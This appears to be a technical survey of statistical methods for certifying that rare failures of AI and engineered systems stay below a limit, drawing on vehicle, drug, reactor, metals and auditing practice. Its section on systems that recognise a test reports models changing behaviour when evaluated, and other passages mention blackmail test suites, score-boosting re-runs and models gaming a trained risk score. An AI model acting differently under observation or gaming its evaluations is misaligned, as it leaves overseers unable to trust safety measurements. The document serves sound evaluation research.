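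A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so in principle one could add up the probabilities of all its harmful answers. There are far too many to list, but the combined probability of those one does find is a lower bound on the probability of harm. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, July 2026) turns this into a search method. Its algorithm builds a tree of partial answers to one fixed prompt and explores the branches that look most likely to become harmful. When a partial answer is already harmful, the algorithm stops exploring that branch and adds its probability to the total. Even if the search is poor, the total cannot exceed the true probability of harm, and this holds with certainty, not just with 95% confidence.

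The saving is in the lower bound, which can show that a model is unsafe but never that it is safe. A certifier needs an upper bound, and for that Nazeri and colleagues use the ordinary Clopper–Pearson interval. With a budget of 1,000 generated tokens, their lower bounds ranged from zero to about one in a million, while the upper ends of the 95% intervals from sampling ranged from 4% to 28%. Each experiment included several settings of the model and took about an hour on one high-end graphics card. In three of the four experiments, an answer counted as "harmful" if it contained a term from a short list.

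Adding up the probabilities of harmless answers in the same way would give an upper bound on harm, but to show that harm is below one in 1,000, the search would have to cover 99.9% of the model's probability. For long answers, that probability is usually spread over too many different texts to search.

### Giving credit for prior confidence

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it. Bayesian inference can use this knowledge, but it normally requires a complete prior distribution over failure rates. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), Zhao, Salako and colleagues warn that when a test produces few or no failures, the result depends heavily on the prior's shape. An assessor who picks a prior for convenience may add assumptions she can't justify.

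Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less. The assessor states a confidence θ that the failure rate is at or below some ambitious goal ε. The method then considers every prior consistent with that statement and uses the one that gives the least favourable conclusion. For a clean test this prior is easy to find. It puts the probability θ exactly at ε, because that is the worst rate that still meets the goal. It puts the rest just above the required limit p, because unsafe systems with that rate are the most likely to pass. After n clean miles, the probability that a vehicle is within the limit is then at least

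θe^(−nε) / (θe^(−nε) + (1 − θ)e^(−np)).

Setting this to 95% and solving for n gives

n = ln(19(1 − θ)/θ) / (p − ε).

*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) shows how prior confidence can reduce the testing required for autonomous vehicles. To show with 95% confidence that the vehicles' fatality rate is no higher than the average for American drivers, about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, a classical test requires 275 million miles without a death. With 90% prior confidence that the vehicles are 100 times safer than that average, the requirement falls to 69 million miles.

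The formula also shows how much the saving depends on the prior confidence:

| Prior confidence that the vehicle is 100 times safer than the limit | Miles without a death for 95% posterior confidence | Chance that a vehicle just above the limit completes them |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million | 0.6% |
| 50% | 273 million | 5.1% |
| 80% | 144 million | 21% |
| 90% | 69 million | 47% |
| 95% | 0 | 100% |

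An assessor with less than 50% prior confidence needs about as many miles as the classical test requires, or more. An assessor who starts with 95% confidence needs no road test, because she already has the required confidence.

The last column shows that the result is not an exact bound. An unsafe vehicle just above the limit has a 47% chance of passing the 69-million-mile test, compared with 5% for the classical test. The Bayesian claim can still be true, because it concerns the share of certified vehicles that are unsafe. If only 10% of vehicles are unsafe before testing and 47% of those pass, about 5% of the certificates are false. This probability is only as reliable as the assumed 10%, and many readers mistakenly think a classical bound gives it to them.

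The assessor therefore needs evidence to justify her prior confidence, which is hard to get at these failure rates. A road test would need about 21 billion miles without a death to give 90% classical confidence in a rate 100 times below the limit. Zhao and colleagues suggest looking at the share of similar systems, verified in similar ways, that proved free of safety faults after long use. Showing with 95% confidence that this share is at least 90% takes 29 such systems, all free of safety faults, and each would need a very long record. Zhao and colleagues also suggest using evidence from simulation and from verification of conventional safety subsystems, such as one that stops the vehicle. Bishop and colleagues caution that nobody can estimate how effective such a subsystem is independently of the vehicle it protects.

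A single failure can also reverse the saving. After a death, the worst prior is one in which vehicles that meet the goal are almost perfect, because the death is then strong evidence that this vehicle isn't one of them. Zhao and colleagues require a floor on the failure rate, for example 10⁻¹⁵ per mile, so that a death doesn't completely rule out that the vehicle meets the goal. With that floor and 90% prior confidence, one death raises the requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion, compared with 435 million for a classical test that allows one death.

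Bishop and colleagues therefore recommend a more modest claim, about safety over a limited period instead of the long-run failure rate. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that a vehicle type's accident risk over the period is negligible. Before any driving, the probability of no accident in the period is at least 90%. After n miles without an accident, even the worst prior gives a probability of at least 97% that the next n miles will also be free of accidents. A developer can use such calculations to decide how fast to expand a fleet. The guarantee still depends on the initial 90%, but it no longer requires hundreds of millions of miles of driving before the first vehicle enters service.

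### Extrapolating from near-failures

A pass/fail test treats a narrow escape like any other pass. If each trial also has a score for how close it came to failure, the highest scores may indicate how often worse ones will occur. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used this idea to forecast failures of language models. For each query, they measure the probability q that the model responds with a particular unwanted behaviour, and convert it to a score

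ψ = −ln(−ln q).

They assume that for high scores, the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above ψ is a straight line, aψ + b. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the evaluation and extend it. On the extended line, one query in n scores above −(ln n + b)/a.

For example, suppose that one query in 100 has a probability of at least 10⁻⁶ of producing the behaviour, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent shrinks by a third with each tenfold increase in queries, so the forecast probability is 10⁻²·⁷, or about 0.2%, for the worst query in 10,000 and about 1.7% for the worst in 100,000.

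The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) explains that the theory describes the tail with a scale parameter and a shape parameter, and that the shape parameter determines how heavy the tail is. Jones and colleagues fix the shape in advance by assuming a Gumbel tail, one of three types the theory allows. The forecast is fitted only to the few largest observations, so an evaluation of 1,000 queries provides ten data points.

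Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts by generating up to 100,000 queries per topic and comparing small evaluation sets with much larger simulated deployments. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000 in misuse tests, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual highest probability. Over all combinations of sizes, 72% were that close. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. The forecast was too low in 34% of cases.

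An upper bound that was too low 34% of the time would be useless as a 95% bound, although the forecasts were not meant as bounds. They have no uncertainty estimates, which Jones and colleagues leave for later work. A certifier could add a margin to the forecasts, but she would need to know how large the errors are for her own system and queries.

A follow-up, *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026), identifies two assumptions behind the method. The tail must remain straight up to the scale of deployment, and the evaluation must include the kinds of query that cause the highest scores in deployment. The second assumption fails in the same way as a proposal that misses the tunnels. If a dangerous kind of query makes up one in 10,000, an evaluation of 900 queries has a 91% chance of containing none, in which case the line describes only the other queries. A deployment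 of 90,000 queries will contain about nine dangerous ones.

They tested the forecast on real user prompts labelled as toxic, scoring each by the probability that the model's answer would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. In one example, they extrapolated from 250 prompts to 2,050, only about eight times as many, and the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60. They chose this example to illustrate a large error, but the underestimate was even larger for eight of the 40 sets of prompts.

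Angell and colleagues had more success when they combined extrapolation with their importance-sampling estimates, and they predicted the worst-case risk on unseen queries well. However, their data consisted of 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests, split at random between the evaluation and deployment sets. Almost every request in the deployment set also appeared in the evaluation set with different wording, so the experiment barely tests whether the method can anticipate a new kind of failure.

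Schwarzer and Niekum propose fine-tuning the model so that its highest scores follow the line more closely, instead of changing the forecast. This reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 in a game where a model must keep a password secret, and a gentler version reduced it by a factor of 3.2 on the toxic prompts. They warn that training against a risk score can make it a worse measure of risk, because a model may learn to score well without becoming safer. In the password game, the score covered only the first token of the reply, so they sampled longer replies to check that the model had not learned to reveal the password later.

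## When does an exact bound give false assurance?

An exact bound accounts only for chance variation in sampling. It assumes that the trials are independent, that they come from the conditions of use, that the certifier fixed her plan in advance and that every score is correct. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating whole AI systems, states the first two assumptions when it requires 2,995 trials without a failure to support a limit of one in 1,000. When an assumption fails, the formula still gives a bound, but it is usually too low, and in most cases one can calculate by how much.

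### Prompts that fail together

Benchmark writers often start from a few dozen templates and vary the wording. If a model fails on one version of a template, it will probably fail on others, so 25 versions carry less information than 25 unrelated prompts. Statisticians measure the loss by the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between the results of two prompts from the same template. The design effect is the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance of the observed failure rate. Kaur gives the example of 25 prompts per template and ρ = 0.1, which makes it 3.4. Dividing the number of prompts by this factor gives the effective sample size, so 3,000 prompts from 120 such templates are worth about 880.

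Real correlations can be much higher. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule and an average ρ of 0.90, so its design effect is about 40 and its effective sample size is about 130. Repeating a prompt also reduces the effective sample size. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), 120 prompts answered 20 times each gave 2,400 responses with an effective sample size of 407. However many prompts a tester writes for one template, they are equivalent to at most 1/ρ independent trials, which is ten when ρ is 0.1.

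It is tempting to enter the effective sample size into the Clopper–Pearson formula. Kaur advises against it, because the formula describes a whole number of independent trials. The effective sample size reproduces the variance of the failure rate, but not the probability of a clean test, which is what the bound depends on. A beta-binomial model calculates that probability directly. It gives each template its own failure rate, drawn from a beta distribution with parameters

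a = p(1 − ρ)/ρ and b = (1 − p)(1 − ρ)/ρ.

The average failure rate is then p, and all m prompts from one template pass with probability

∏ᵢ₌₀ᵐ⁻¹ (b + i)/(a + b + i).

The certifier raises this to the power of the number of templates, sets the result to α and solves for p. The next table compares the methods for 3,000 clean prompts from 120 templates.

| Treatment of the 3,000 prompts | 95% upper bound |
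|---|---|
| Independent trials | 0.10% |
| Beta-binomial, ρ = 0.1 | 0.20% |
| Effective sample size in Clopper–Pearson, ρ = 0.1 | 0.34% |
| Beta-binomial, ρ = 0.3 | 0.40% |
| No assumption about ρ | 2.5% |

The shortcut happens to err on the safe side here. Choosing ρ is a harder problem, because a test with no failures shows no variation between templates and so can't be used to estimate it. The certifier has to take a value from earlier tests, and the beta-binomial bound is exact only if that value is right and the templates' failure rates follow a beta distribution.

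She can avoid both assumptions by treating each template's share of failures as a severity score between 0 and 1 and applying Gaffke's bound to the 120 scores. This gives the 2.5% bound in the last row, the same as for 120 independent trials. Only more templates will lower this bound, and the templates must be a random sample of the kinds of prompt that occur in use.

The count used for an exact bound must also be in the same units as the claim. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported that four of 328 prompts drew a harmful response when testers sampled five responses per prompt. Four in 328 gives an exact 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that draw at least one harmful response in five. Users receive single responses, though, and the card does not give the number of harmful responses among the 1,640 sampled.

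Combining certificates can also give false assurance if the failures are dependent. Suppose a filter and a monitor each miss at most 1% of attacks. If their misses were independent, at most one attack in 10,000 would get past both. Without evidence of independence, *R-BED* uses the Fréchet bound, which allows for as many as 1% getting past both, since the two may miss the same attacks.

### A test that differs from use

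A test with no failures bounds the failure rate only on the test distribution. Suppose a system fails on every request of one kind and on no others, and that kind makes up one in 10,000 test prompts but 30% of real use. The system has a 74% chance of completing 2,995 trials without a failure. The resulting bound of 0.1% is correct for the test distribution, where the true rate is 0.01%, but in use the system fails 30% of the time. A larger test would probably find this failure, but for a test of any size, some kind of request could be rare enough to escape it. As Kaur points out, a test with no failures therefore puts no limit on the failure rate in use unless some assumption links the two distributions.

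One such assumption is that no kind of input is more than c times as common in use as in testing. Then

p_use ≤ c × p_test,

and the certifier multiplies her bound by c. With c = 10, certifying a limit of one in 1,000 takes 29,956 clean trials instead of 2,995. In the example above c is 3,000, which makes the test useless, as it should.

It helps much less to limit the total variation distance d, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any event. This gives p_use ≤ p_test + d, so if d is 5%, no number of clean trials can certify a failure rate in use below 5%.

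Neither c nor d can come from the clean test. Kaur compared two benchmarks of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found the benchmark prompts 3.1 to 3.5 times as similar to one another as to the queries. This is good evidence of a shift, but c cannot be calculated from similarity of wording. The queries also represent ordinary use, so the comparison does not show how well the benchmarks represent real attacks.

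A certifier with access to usage records can limit c by drawing some of her trials at random from real use. If these make up a share s of all her trials, c is at most 1/s, as in importance sampling. Drawing half the trials this way therefore at most doubles the bound, as long as future use resembles the records.

### Reporting the version that passes

Suppose a developer has 20 versions of a system, all with failure rates just over the limit, and tests each one separately at the 5% level. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The same arithmetic applies to 20 phrasings of the prompts or 20 settings of the judge. According to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026), re-running evaluations under different conditions to raise the score is a known industry practice.

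The simplest remedy is the union bound. The probability that at least one of several errors occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities, whether or not they are independent. With K candidates, the certifier therefore tests each at level α/K. For a failure limit of one in 1,000, each of 20 candidates needs 5,989 trials without a failure instead of 2,995, and each of 1,000 candidates needs about 9,900. The correction often makes little difference when there are few candidates. *SafeRestore* (2026), a study of industrial image restoration, divided a permitted error of 10% between two measures. Removing that correction lowered its largest bound from 16.7% to 15.7%, which was not enough to change the conclusion.

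Correcting for selection takes more calibration data when software searches over many settings. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), Badshah, Emami and Sajjad calibrate an automated judge that gives a verdict only when its uncertainty is below a threshold. A second threshold applies when the judge first consults the web. Their Clopper–Pearson guarantee holds for any fixed pair of thresholds, but the algorithm picks the best pair from a grid, so they also report a conservative variant that divides the bound's permitted error probability by the number of pairs. With 1,000 candidate values for each threshold, and so a million pairs, a calibration set with no errors would have to be 5.6 times as large as for one fixed pair.

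The union bound must count every version the developer might have tested, not just the ones she did. If each failed attempt returns only "not certified", counting attempts is enough, because her next version cannot depend on the details of the test. If she sees which prompts failed, she can patch exactly those, and there are then too many possible versions for the bound to be useful. AI agents that improve themselves against a benchmark raise the same problem. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) gives each candidate change its own error allowance and splits that allowance between two bounds, one on the number of tasks whose results changed and one on the share of those results that improved.

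A held-out safety test, like the one Thomas and colleagues used in 2015, usually needs fewer trials. A single test on fresh trials can use the full 5% error allowance, however the developer chose the version. If the version fails, a second attempt needs new trials and its own share of the error. A certifier who expects repeat submissions can allow 2.5% for the first attempt, 1.25% for the second and so on, so that the total never exceeds 5%. The first three attempts then require 3,688, 4,380 and 5,073 clean trials.

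### Stopping when the result looks good

A certifier who recalculates an ordinary bound as results arrive gives an unsafe system many chances to pass. In the earlier example, one extra chance after a first failure raised the false certification rate from 5% to 7.6%. If she checks after every trial and continues until the bound is low enough or a sixth failure occurs, the rate is about 13%. If she never gives up, a system exactly at the limit is certain to pass eventually. For this reason, *AV-AIVAT* (2026), a method for evaluating game-playing agents, rejects fixed-sample intervals for any test that may stop early.

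A confidence sequence is a series of bounds that all hold at once:

P(Uₙ ≥ p for every n) ≥ 1 − α.

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) builds a bound that holds at all sample sizes at once by allotting an error probability of 6α/(π²n²) to trial n. These probabilities add up to α, so by the union bound the certifier may check the results as often as she likes. For a two-sided 95% Hoeffding interval with 1,000 trials, the margin grows from 0.043 to 0.095. With the same schedule, the Clopper–Pearson bound would require about 23,600 trials without a failure to put an upper limit of one in 1,000 on the failure rate, eight times as many as when the sample size is fixed in advance.

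Most of those extra trials come from the crude way the method allows a stop after every trial. The betting bounds for severity scores do better. Ville's inequality, from 1939, extends their guarantee from the gambler's final wealth to the highest wealth she ever reaches, so the certifier can stop as soon as her wealth hits the target. If she divides her starting money equally between the largest allowed stake and half that stake, she needs about 3,530 trials with no failures, or about 8,760 with one. Fixed plans need 2,995 trials with no failures, or about 4,740 with one.

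*Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that a bound is valid under every stopping rule exactly when it is valid at all times simultaneously. A bound without simultaneous validity would be invalid under the rule "stop when the bound first fails".

Two recent methods apply this to language models. In *CITE*, Ota, Iwase and colleagues (2026) certify that a chosen answer is the one a model gives most often. To do this, their method bounds the probability of every answer not yet seen, at every sample size. After 1,000 samples, with 5% total error, that bound is 0.88%. With the same share of the error, it would be 0.41% for one answer named in advance and one fixed sample size. They stress that the most frequent answer need not be correct. *CELEUS* (2026) draws questions from a benchmark and can stop whenever the estimate is precise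 enough. Its guarantee concerns the average over the benchmark's questions, so it does not account for differences between the benchmark and actual use.

### A judge that misses failures

Suppose an automated judge catches 80% of failures and raises no false alarms. A system that fails once in 1,000 runs then has a 9.1% chance of completing 2,995 trials without a flag, instead of 5%. To correct for this, the certifier can either divide her bound by 0.8, which raises it from 0.10% to 0.125%, or run 3,744 trials to keep it at 0.10%.

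*Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) derives the same limit, the flagged rate divided by the judge's sensitivity (the share of failures it catches), and proves that no tighter limit follows from this information alone. The limit holds even when repeated judgments are not independent, and they rarely are. Asking the same judge again therefore does little to recover the failures it missed. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of the same item by one model were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings on one benchmark.

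The certifier seldom knows the judge's sensitivity exactly. If the judge caught 80 of 100 known failures, the Clopper–Pearson lower bound on its sensitivity is 70.8% at 97.5% confidence. Combining this with a 97.5% bound on the flagged rate keeps the total error within 5%, and the test then needs about 5,200 clean trials. The result is exact if the 100 failures are a random sample of the system's failures in use. But if the system fails once per 1,000 runs, people would have to check about 100,000 runs to collect 100 failures. Testers are therefore likely to borrow failures from other models, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows that sharing calibration between models can bias a comparison enough to favour the wrong model.

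False alarms make it harder to distinguish a perfect system from one whose failure rate is at the limit. If the judge also flags 1% of harmless runs, it flags 1% of the perfect system's runs and 1.08% of the other system's. Distinguishing the two takes about 100,000 runs, even if the certifier knows both of the judge's error rates exactly. She can avoid this by having a person review every flag, which means about 37 reviews in a test of 3,744 runs. She then needs to correct only for the failures the judge missed.

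Most published corrections try to do without such reviews, and they are approximate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula that Rogan and Gladen devised in 1978. In terms of failures it is

p = (r − f)/(s − f),

where r is the flagged rate, s the sensitivity and f the share of harmless runs that the judge flags. The estimate stays unbiased when failures are more common in the calibration data than in the test, provided that s and f are the same in both. Its interval is an adjusted Wald interval with the weaknesses that implies for rare failures.

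In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) address certification directly and describe their control of false certification as a finite-sample guarantee. However, their theorem guarantees only that the error rate is at most the promised level plus a term that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. They acknowledge that their normal approximations may lose precision for rare failures and suggest Clopper–Pearson bounds as a future improvement. Their main simulation used a failure limit of 25% with 100 human labels. At a failure rate of one in 1,000, a set of 100 labels contains no failures nine times out of ten, and in those cases the sensitivity cannot be estimated.

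They also derive a condition for when using a judge is better than using the human labels alone. When the limit is one failure in 1,000 runs, the system fails half that often and the judge catches 95% of failures, the judge helps only if it flags fewer than about one in 2,800 harmless runs.

Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, restrict the judge's error rates to ranges estimated from human labels. In their stratified version, this reduces the average squared error of the estimate by up to 30%, in exchange for some bias. Because of that bias, and because the default ranges are 75% intervals, the method estimates a failure rate but does not bound it.

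Badshah and colleagues offer an exact guarantee for fixed thresholds, but it limits only the share of accepted verdicts that are wrong. If a system fails once in 1,000 runs, a judge that passes every run is wrong 0.1% of the time but misses every failure.

All these corrections require agreement on what counts as a failure. *ASSERT* (Fogliato, Palia and colleagues, 2026) gave three judges the same 120 conversations and the same written rules on deception. One judge found 80% of the conversations compliant and another found 95%. Two judges whose compliance rates differed by only two percentage points both flagged ten conversations but disagreed about 26 others. When one judge's scoring was repeated five times, its compliance rate stayed between 81% and 83%. A confidence interval that reflects only sampling error leaves out most of this variation.

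### A guarantee about something else

Engineers sometimes certify a controller with a conformal prediction theorem meant for another purpose. Conformal prediction uses calibration examples to turn a single prediction into a set of possible answers that should contain the right one. Its training-conditional version guarantees, with confidence 1 − δ, that the set built from the given calibration data will contain the next result with probability at least 1 − E. Several papers from 2024 applied this guarantee to runs classified only as safe or unsafe, and interpreted E as an upper bound on the failure rate. Coppola and Mazo (2025) argue in *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals* that this interpretation is invalid.

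The counterexample needs only two calibration runs. At the chosen setting, the method predicts "safe or unsafe" if both runs were unsafe and "safe" otherwise. The theorem guarantees that, with probability at least E², the prediction will contain the next result with probability at least 1 − E. Suppose E is 50% and the true failure rate is 60%. The prediction "safe" is right only 40% of the time, below the required 50%. But "safe or unsafe" is always right, and it comes up 36% of the time, more often than the guaranteed 25%. The theorem therefore holds only because of predictions that carry no information. An engineer who saw one safe and one unsafe run might report with 25% confidence that the failure rate is at most 50%. Since the true rate is 60%, that report would be wrong every time.

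The objection seems right, but the theorem still has a narrower use. If the engineer fixes E and the settings beforehand, and refuses a certificate whenever the prediction is "safe or unsafe", her probability of certifying a system whose failure rate exceeds E is at most δ. But this is just the ordinary binomial test with a fixed number of tolerated failures. The theorem doesn't apply if she chooses the settings after counting the failures, a mistake that Coppola and Mazo find in one of the papers they criticise.

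*Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak, 2026) corrects that mistake with a union bound over every possible number of failures. For K runs, this divides the permitted error by K + 1, so the corrected bound is always looser than the binomial one. With 1,500 runs of a simulated oscillator and a permitted error of one in a billion, the corrected bound averaged 2.80% and the binomial bound 2.26%. The gap is proportionally wider at 95% confidence, where 2,995 runs without a failure give 0.37% instead of 0.10%.

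Without the repair, the conformal formula gives the same number as Clopper–Pearson. A published certificate of this kind may therefore state a correct bound but cite a theorem that does not support it. Coppola and Mazo recommend binomial intervals for such problems. Dietrich and colleagues in effect do the same, finding that these intervals give tight bounds with minimal assumptions.

### Systems that recognise a test

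If a system behaves differently when it recognises a test, the trials it recognises are not samples of its behaviour in use. Suppose it recognises a share s of trials and never fails in them, but fails at its usual rate p in the rest. The expected failure rate in the test is then (1 − s)p, so the bound must be divided by 1 − s to give a bound on p. After 2,995 trials without a failure, the bound on p is 0.14% if s is 29%, and 1% if s is 90%. If the system recognises every trial, the test gives no bound on p, however many trials are run.

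The 29% figure comes from Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. *Evaluation Awareness*, by hugobowne, reports that an analysis of the model's internal activations found signs that it considered a test possible in about that share of transcripts from the main behavioural suite. These signs do not prove that the model behaved differently. However, the relevant share is among runs that would otherwise have failed. That share may be higher than 29%, because the clearest spoken signs of awareness appeared mainly in the most extreme scenarios and in those that hinted at a test.

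Other models do change their behaviour when prompts are presented as an evaluation. In *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), this raised one model's refusal rate by 11.8 percentage points compared with a neutral presentation, though the pilot used only 20 different items.

A model can recognize tests that are also clustered. Willison (2025) quotes the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, in which Anthropic declined to report full results from a suite of tests for blackmail and similar acts. The suite consisted of many variants of three scenarios, and the model often remarked that it was being tested. Even if the model had not recognized the tests, three independent scenarios without a failure would give a 95% upper bound of 63% on the failure rate.

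OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports that the model exceeded its authorised target in 0% of cases on a new test, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A drop that large is strong evidence that behaviour on the test changed. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings, and that readers should consider the result alongside the findings on evaluation awareness.

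## What statistical evidence do other certification regimes demand?

For decades, regulators of drugs, reactors and aircraft have had to judge whether harmful events are rare enough. Their rules differ in the quantity they bound, the confidence level, whether the method is exact, and what they accept when no practical test can show that the target is met. Regulators seem to accept approximate intervals where harmful events are plentiful, bounds that assume nothing about the shape of the distribution where events are scarce, and evidence about how engineers designed and built the system where neither works. This pattern is roughly right, but metals testing and nuclear software don't fit it well.

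### Drug trials that wait for events

In 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began asking for evidence that new drugs for type 2 diabetes do not damage the heart. Its guidance set limits on a risk ratio, which is the rate of heart attacks, strokes and similar events among patients on the drug divided by the rate in a comparison group. Before approval, the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval for this ratio had to be below 1.8. If it was above 1.3, the developer had to run a further trial after approval to show that it was below 1.3.

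The usual interval is approximate. With two equal groups and D events in total, the standard error of the logarithm of the observed ratio R is about 2/√D, so the upper end is

U = R × e^(1.96 × 2/√D).

A drug with no effect on the heart needs about 122 events for a 90% chance of meeting the 1.8 margin, and about 611 for the 1.3 margin.

With 611 events, the approximation is accurate. Suppose the true ratio is 1.3, so the drug should fail. Each event then occurs in the drug group with probability 1.3/2.3, and the binomial distribution gives the chance of any split. The drug passes if no more than 321 of the 611 events occur in its group. That happens about 2.6% of the time, close to the intended 2.5%.

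A developer cannot pass by running too small a trial, because the interval is wide when there are few events and the ratio is undefined when there are none. By contrast, the Wald bound on a failure rate drops to zero when nothing fails, so a system could pass on a very small test. The trial of the drug saxagliptin, published in 2013, followed 16,492 patients and recorded 1,222 events, and its interval for the ratio ran from 0.89 to 1.12. In the same trial, patients on the drug went to hospital for heart failure 27% more often, a harm that the main measure did not include.

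In draft guidance in 2020, the FDA proposed replacing both margins with a minimum amount of exposure, including at least 1,500 patients treated for a year or more, because the trials had not found that the newer drugs caused more heart attacks or strokes. By the rule of three, a harm that none of these patients suffers has a yearly risk below about 0.2%. The international guideline ICH E1, from 1994, includes the same calculation for 100 patients treated for a year without a serious adverse event, which supports an upper bound of 3% on the yearly incidence. Drug regulators thus use approximate intervals when they can count hundreds of events and the clean-test bound when they see none.

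### 59 runs of a reactor model

If a large pipe breaks in a nuclear power station, the reactor loses cooling water and the fuel heats up. Engineers can't test this on real reactors, so they simulate it. A regulatory guide from the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, explains that engineers who use a realistic model must quantify its uncertainty and show a "high probability" that the accident stays within set limits. One common limit is 1,200 °C for the metal tubes that hold the fuel. A report published by CSN, the Spanish regulator, treats "95/95" as the standard level, which means that at least 95% of possible outcomes must lie below the limit, with at least 95% confidence.

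Engineers usually meet this criterion with a formula that Samuel Wilks published in 1941. They draw the uncertain inputs at random, run the model n times and take the highest temperature as the bound. This bound is too low only if all n runs stay below the true 95th percentile of the temperature. Each run does so with probability 0.95, so all n do with probability 0.95ⁿ. This probability is 5.1% for 58 runs and 4.85% for 59, so 59 runs are the minimum for 95% confidence. The method works for any temperature distribution. The calculation is the zero-failure Clopper–Pearson test with a failure limit of 5%, where a run "fails" if it exceeds the temperature limit.

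The drawback of Wilks' formula is that its bound is high. In *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods*, Hallee and Metzroth (2017) applied the formula to distributions with known percentiles. For a normal curve, the 95th percentile is 1.645 standard deviations above the mean, but the 59-run bound was 2.313, which is 41% higher. Engineers can reduce the excess by making 93 runs and using the second-highest temperature, which gives the same guarantee and lowers the average bound to about 2.1. This is equivalent to a test plan that allows one failure.

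The 5% limit applies only once a rare accident has begun, so the chance of overheating in any given year is far smaller. The same limit would be very lenient for a system in daily use. The 59 runs sample the engineers' uncertainty about the inputs, and the bound is exact only for the model and input distributions they chose.

### 299 specimens of metal

Aircraft designers need a lower bound on the strength of the metal they use. An A-basis value is a strength that at least 99% of the material exceeds, with 95% confidence. A B-basis value lowers the 99% to 90%, at the same confidence. American airworthiness rules require the A-basis value for a part whose failure alone would destroy the structure's integrity, and allow the B-basis value where other parts would take over the load.

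A designer who assumes nothing about the distribution can use the weakest specimen's strength as the bound. Wilks's argument then requires 299 specimens for an A-basis value and 29 for a B-basis value, because 0.99²⁹⁹ and 0.90²⁹ are both just below 0.05. MMPDS (2015), the programme behind the American handbook of aerospace metals, gives 299 as the minimum for its distribution-free method but accepts 100 if a standard curve such as a Weibull distribution fits the data.

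The saving depends on how well the fitted curve describes the metal's strengths. If strengths followed a normal distribution, the A-basis value from 100 specimens would lie 2.68 standard deviations below the sample mean, while the weakest of 299 specimens would lie about 2.87 below it on average. The fitted method would therefore allow a slightly higher design strength from a third of the specimens. But if 2% of the metal came from a faulty process and was much weaker than the rest, a sample of 100 would have a 13% chance of containing none of it, and the fitted value would then be too high. With 299 specimens, the chance of including no weak metal falls to 0.2%.

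Neither number accounts for correlation between specimens. MMPDS requires the 100 specimens to come from at least ten heats, which are separate batches of molten metal. If a whole heat can be weak, 100 specimens from ten heats are closer to ten independent trials than to 100. When one heat in ten is weak, a sample of ten heats includes no weak ones 35% of the time, and cutting more specimens from the same heats does not change that. Benchmark prompts built from a few templates have the same problem.

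Plastics and composites have shorter records than metals, so their testers adjust for small samples. Castillo (2026), in a qualification report for a 3D-printing plastic, describes pooling results across test environments and a "modified coefficient of variation" method. Under that method, the analyst assumes more variation than she measured if the specimens vary suspiciously little. This precaution is sensible, but it is a rule of thumb with no guarantee.

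### Accounts that are mostly correct

Auditors work with severity scores for which Student's t is unreliable, because most entries in a company's books are correct and a few may be badly overstated. In monetary-unit sampling, an auditor draws n dollars at random from the total book value and checks the entry that each dollar belongs to. The taint of a sampled dollar is the fraction of its entry's book value that is overstated. The taint is usually zero, and it is at most 1 if no entry's true value is negative.

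Kenneth Stringer, an American auditor, proposed a bound for such data in 1963. Let U(k) be the Clopper–Pearson bound for k errors in n trials, and sort the taints from largest to smallest, t₁, t₂ and so on. The Stringer bound on the overstated share of the total is

S = U(0) + t₁[U(1) − U(0)] + t₂[U(2) − U(1)] + …

If every error is total, this is the Clopper–Pearson bound, and if there are no errors it is about 3/n. Suppose an auditor samples 100 dollars from accounts worth $1 million and finds two errors, with taints of 0.5 and 0.1. At 95% confidence the bound is

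2.95% + 0.5 × 1.71% + 0.1 × 1.51% = 3.95%,

or about $39,500. Student's t would give only about $14,500.

The Stringer bound has generally been conservative in simulations, but auditors relied on it for decades without a proof that it is exact. Gaffke's bound, which has such a proof, is slightly lower in this example, at about $37,100.

Auditing standards leave the confidence level to professional judgement, and auditors adjust it for other evidence. An auditor who wants at most a 5% risk of missing a serious misstatement may judge that the company's own controls would catch half of them. She can then accept a 10% risk in the sample, which reduces the number of error-free items she needs to show a misstatement rate below L from about 3.0/L to 2.3/L. Like conservative Bayesian inference, this replaces some trials with a judgement that she cannot check from the sample.

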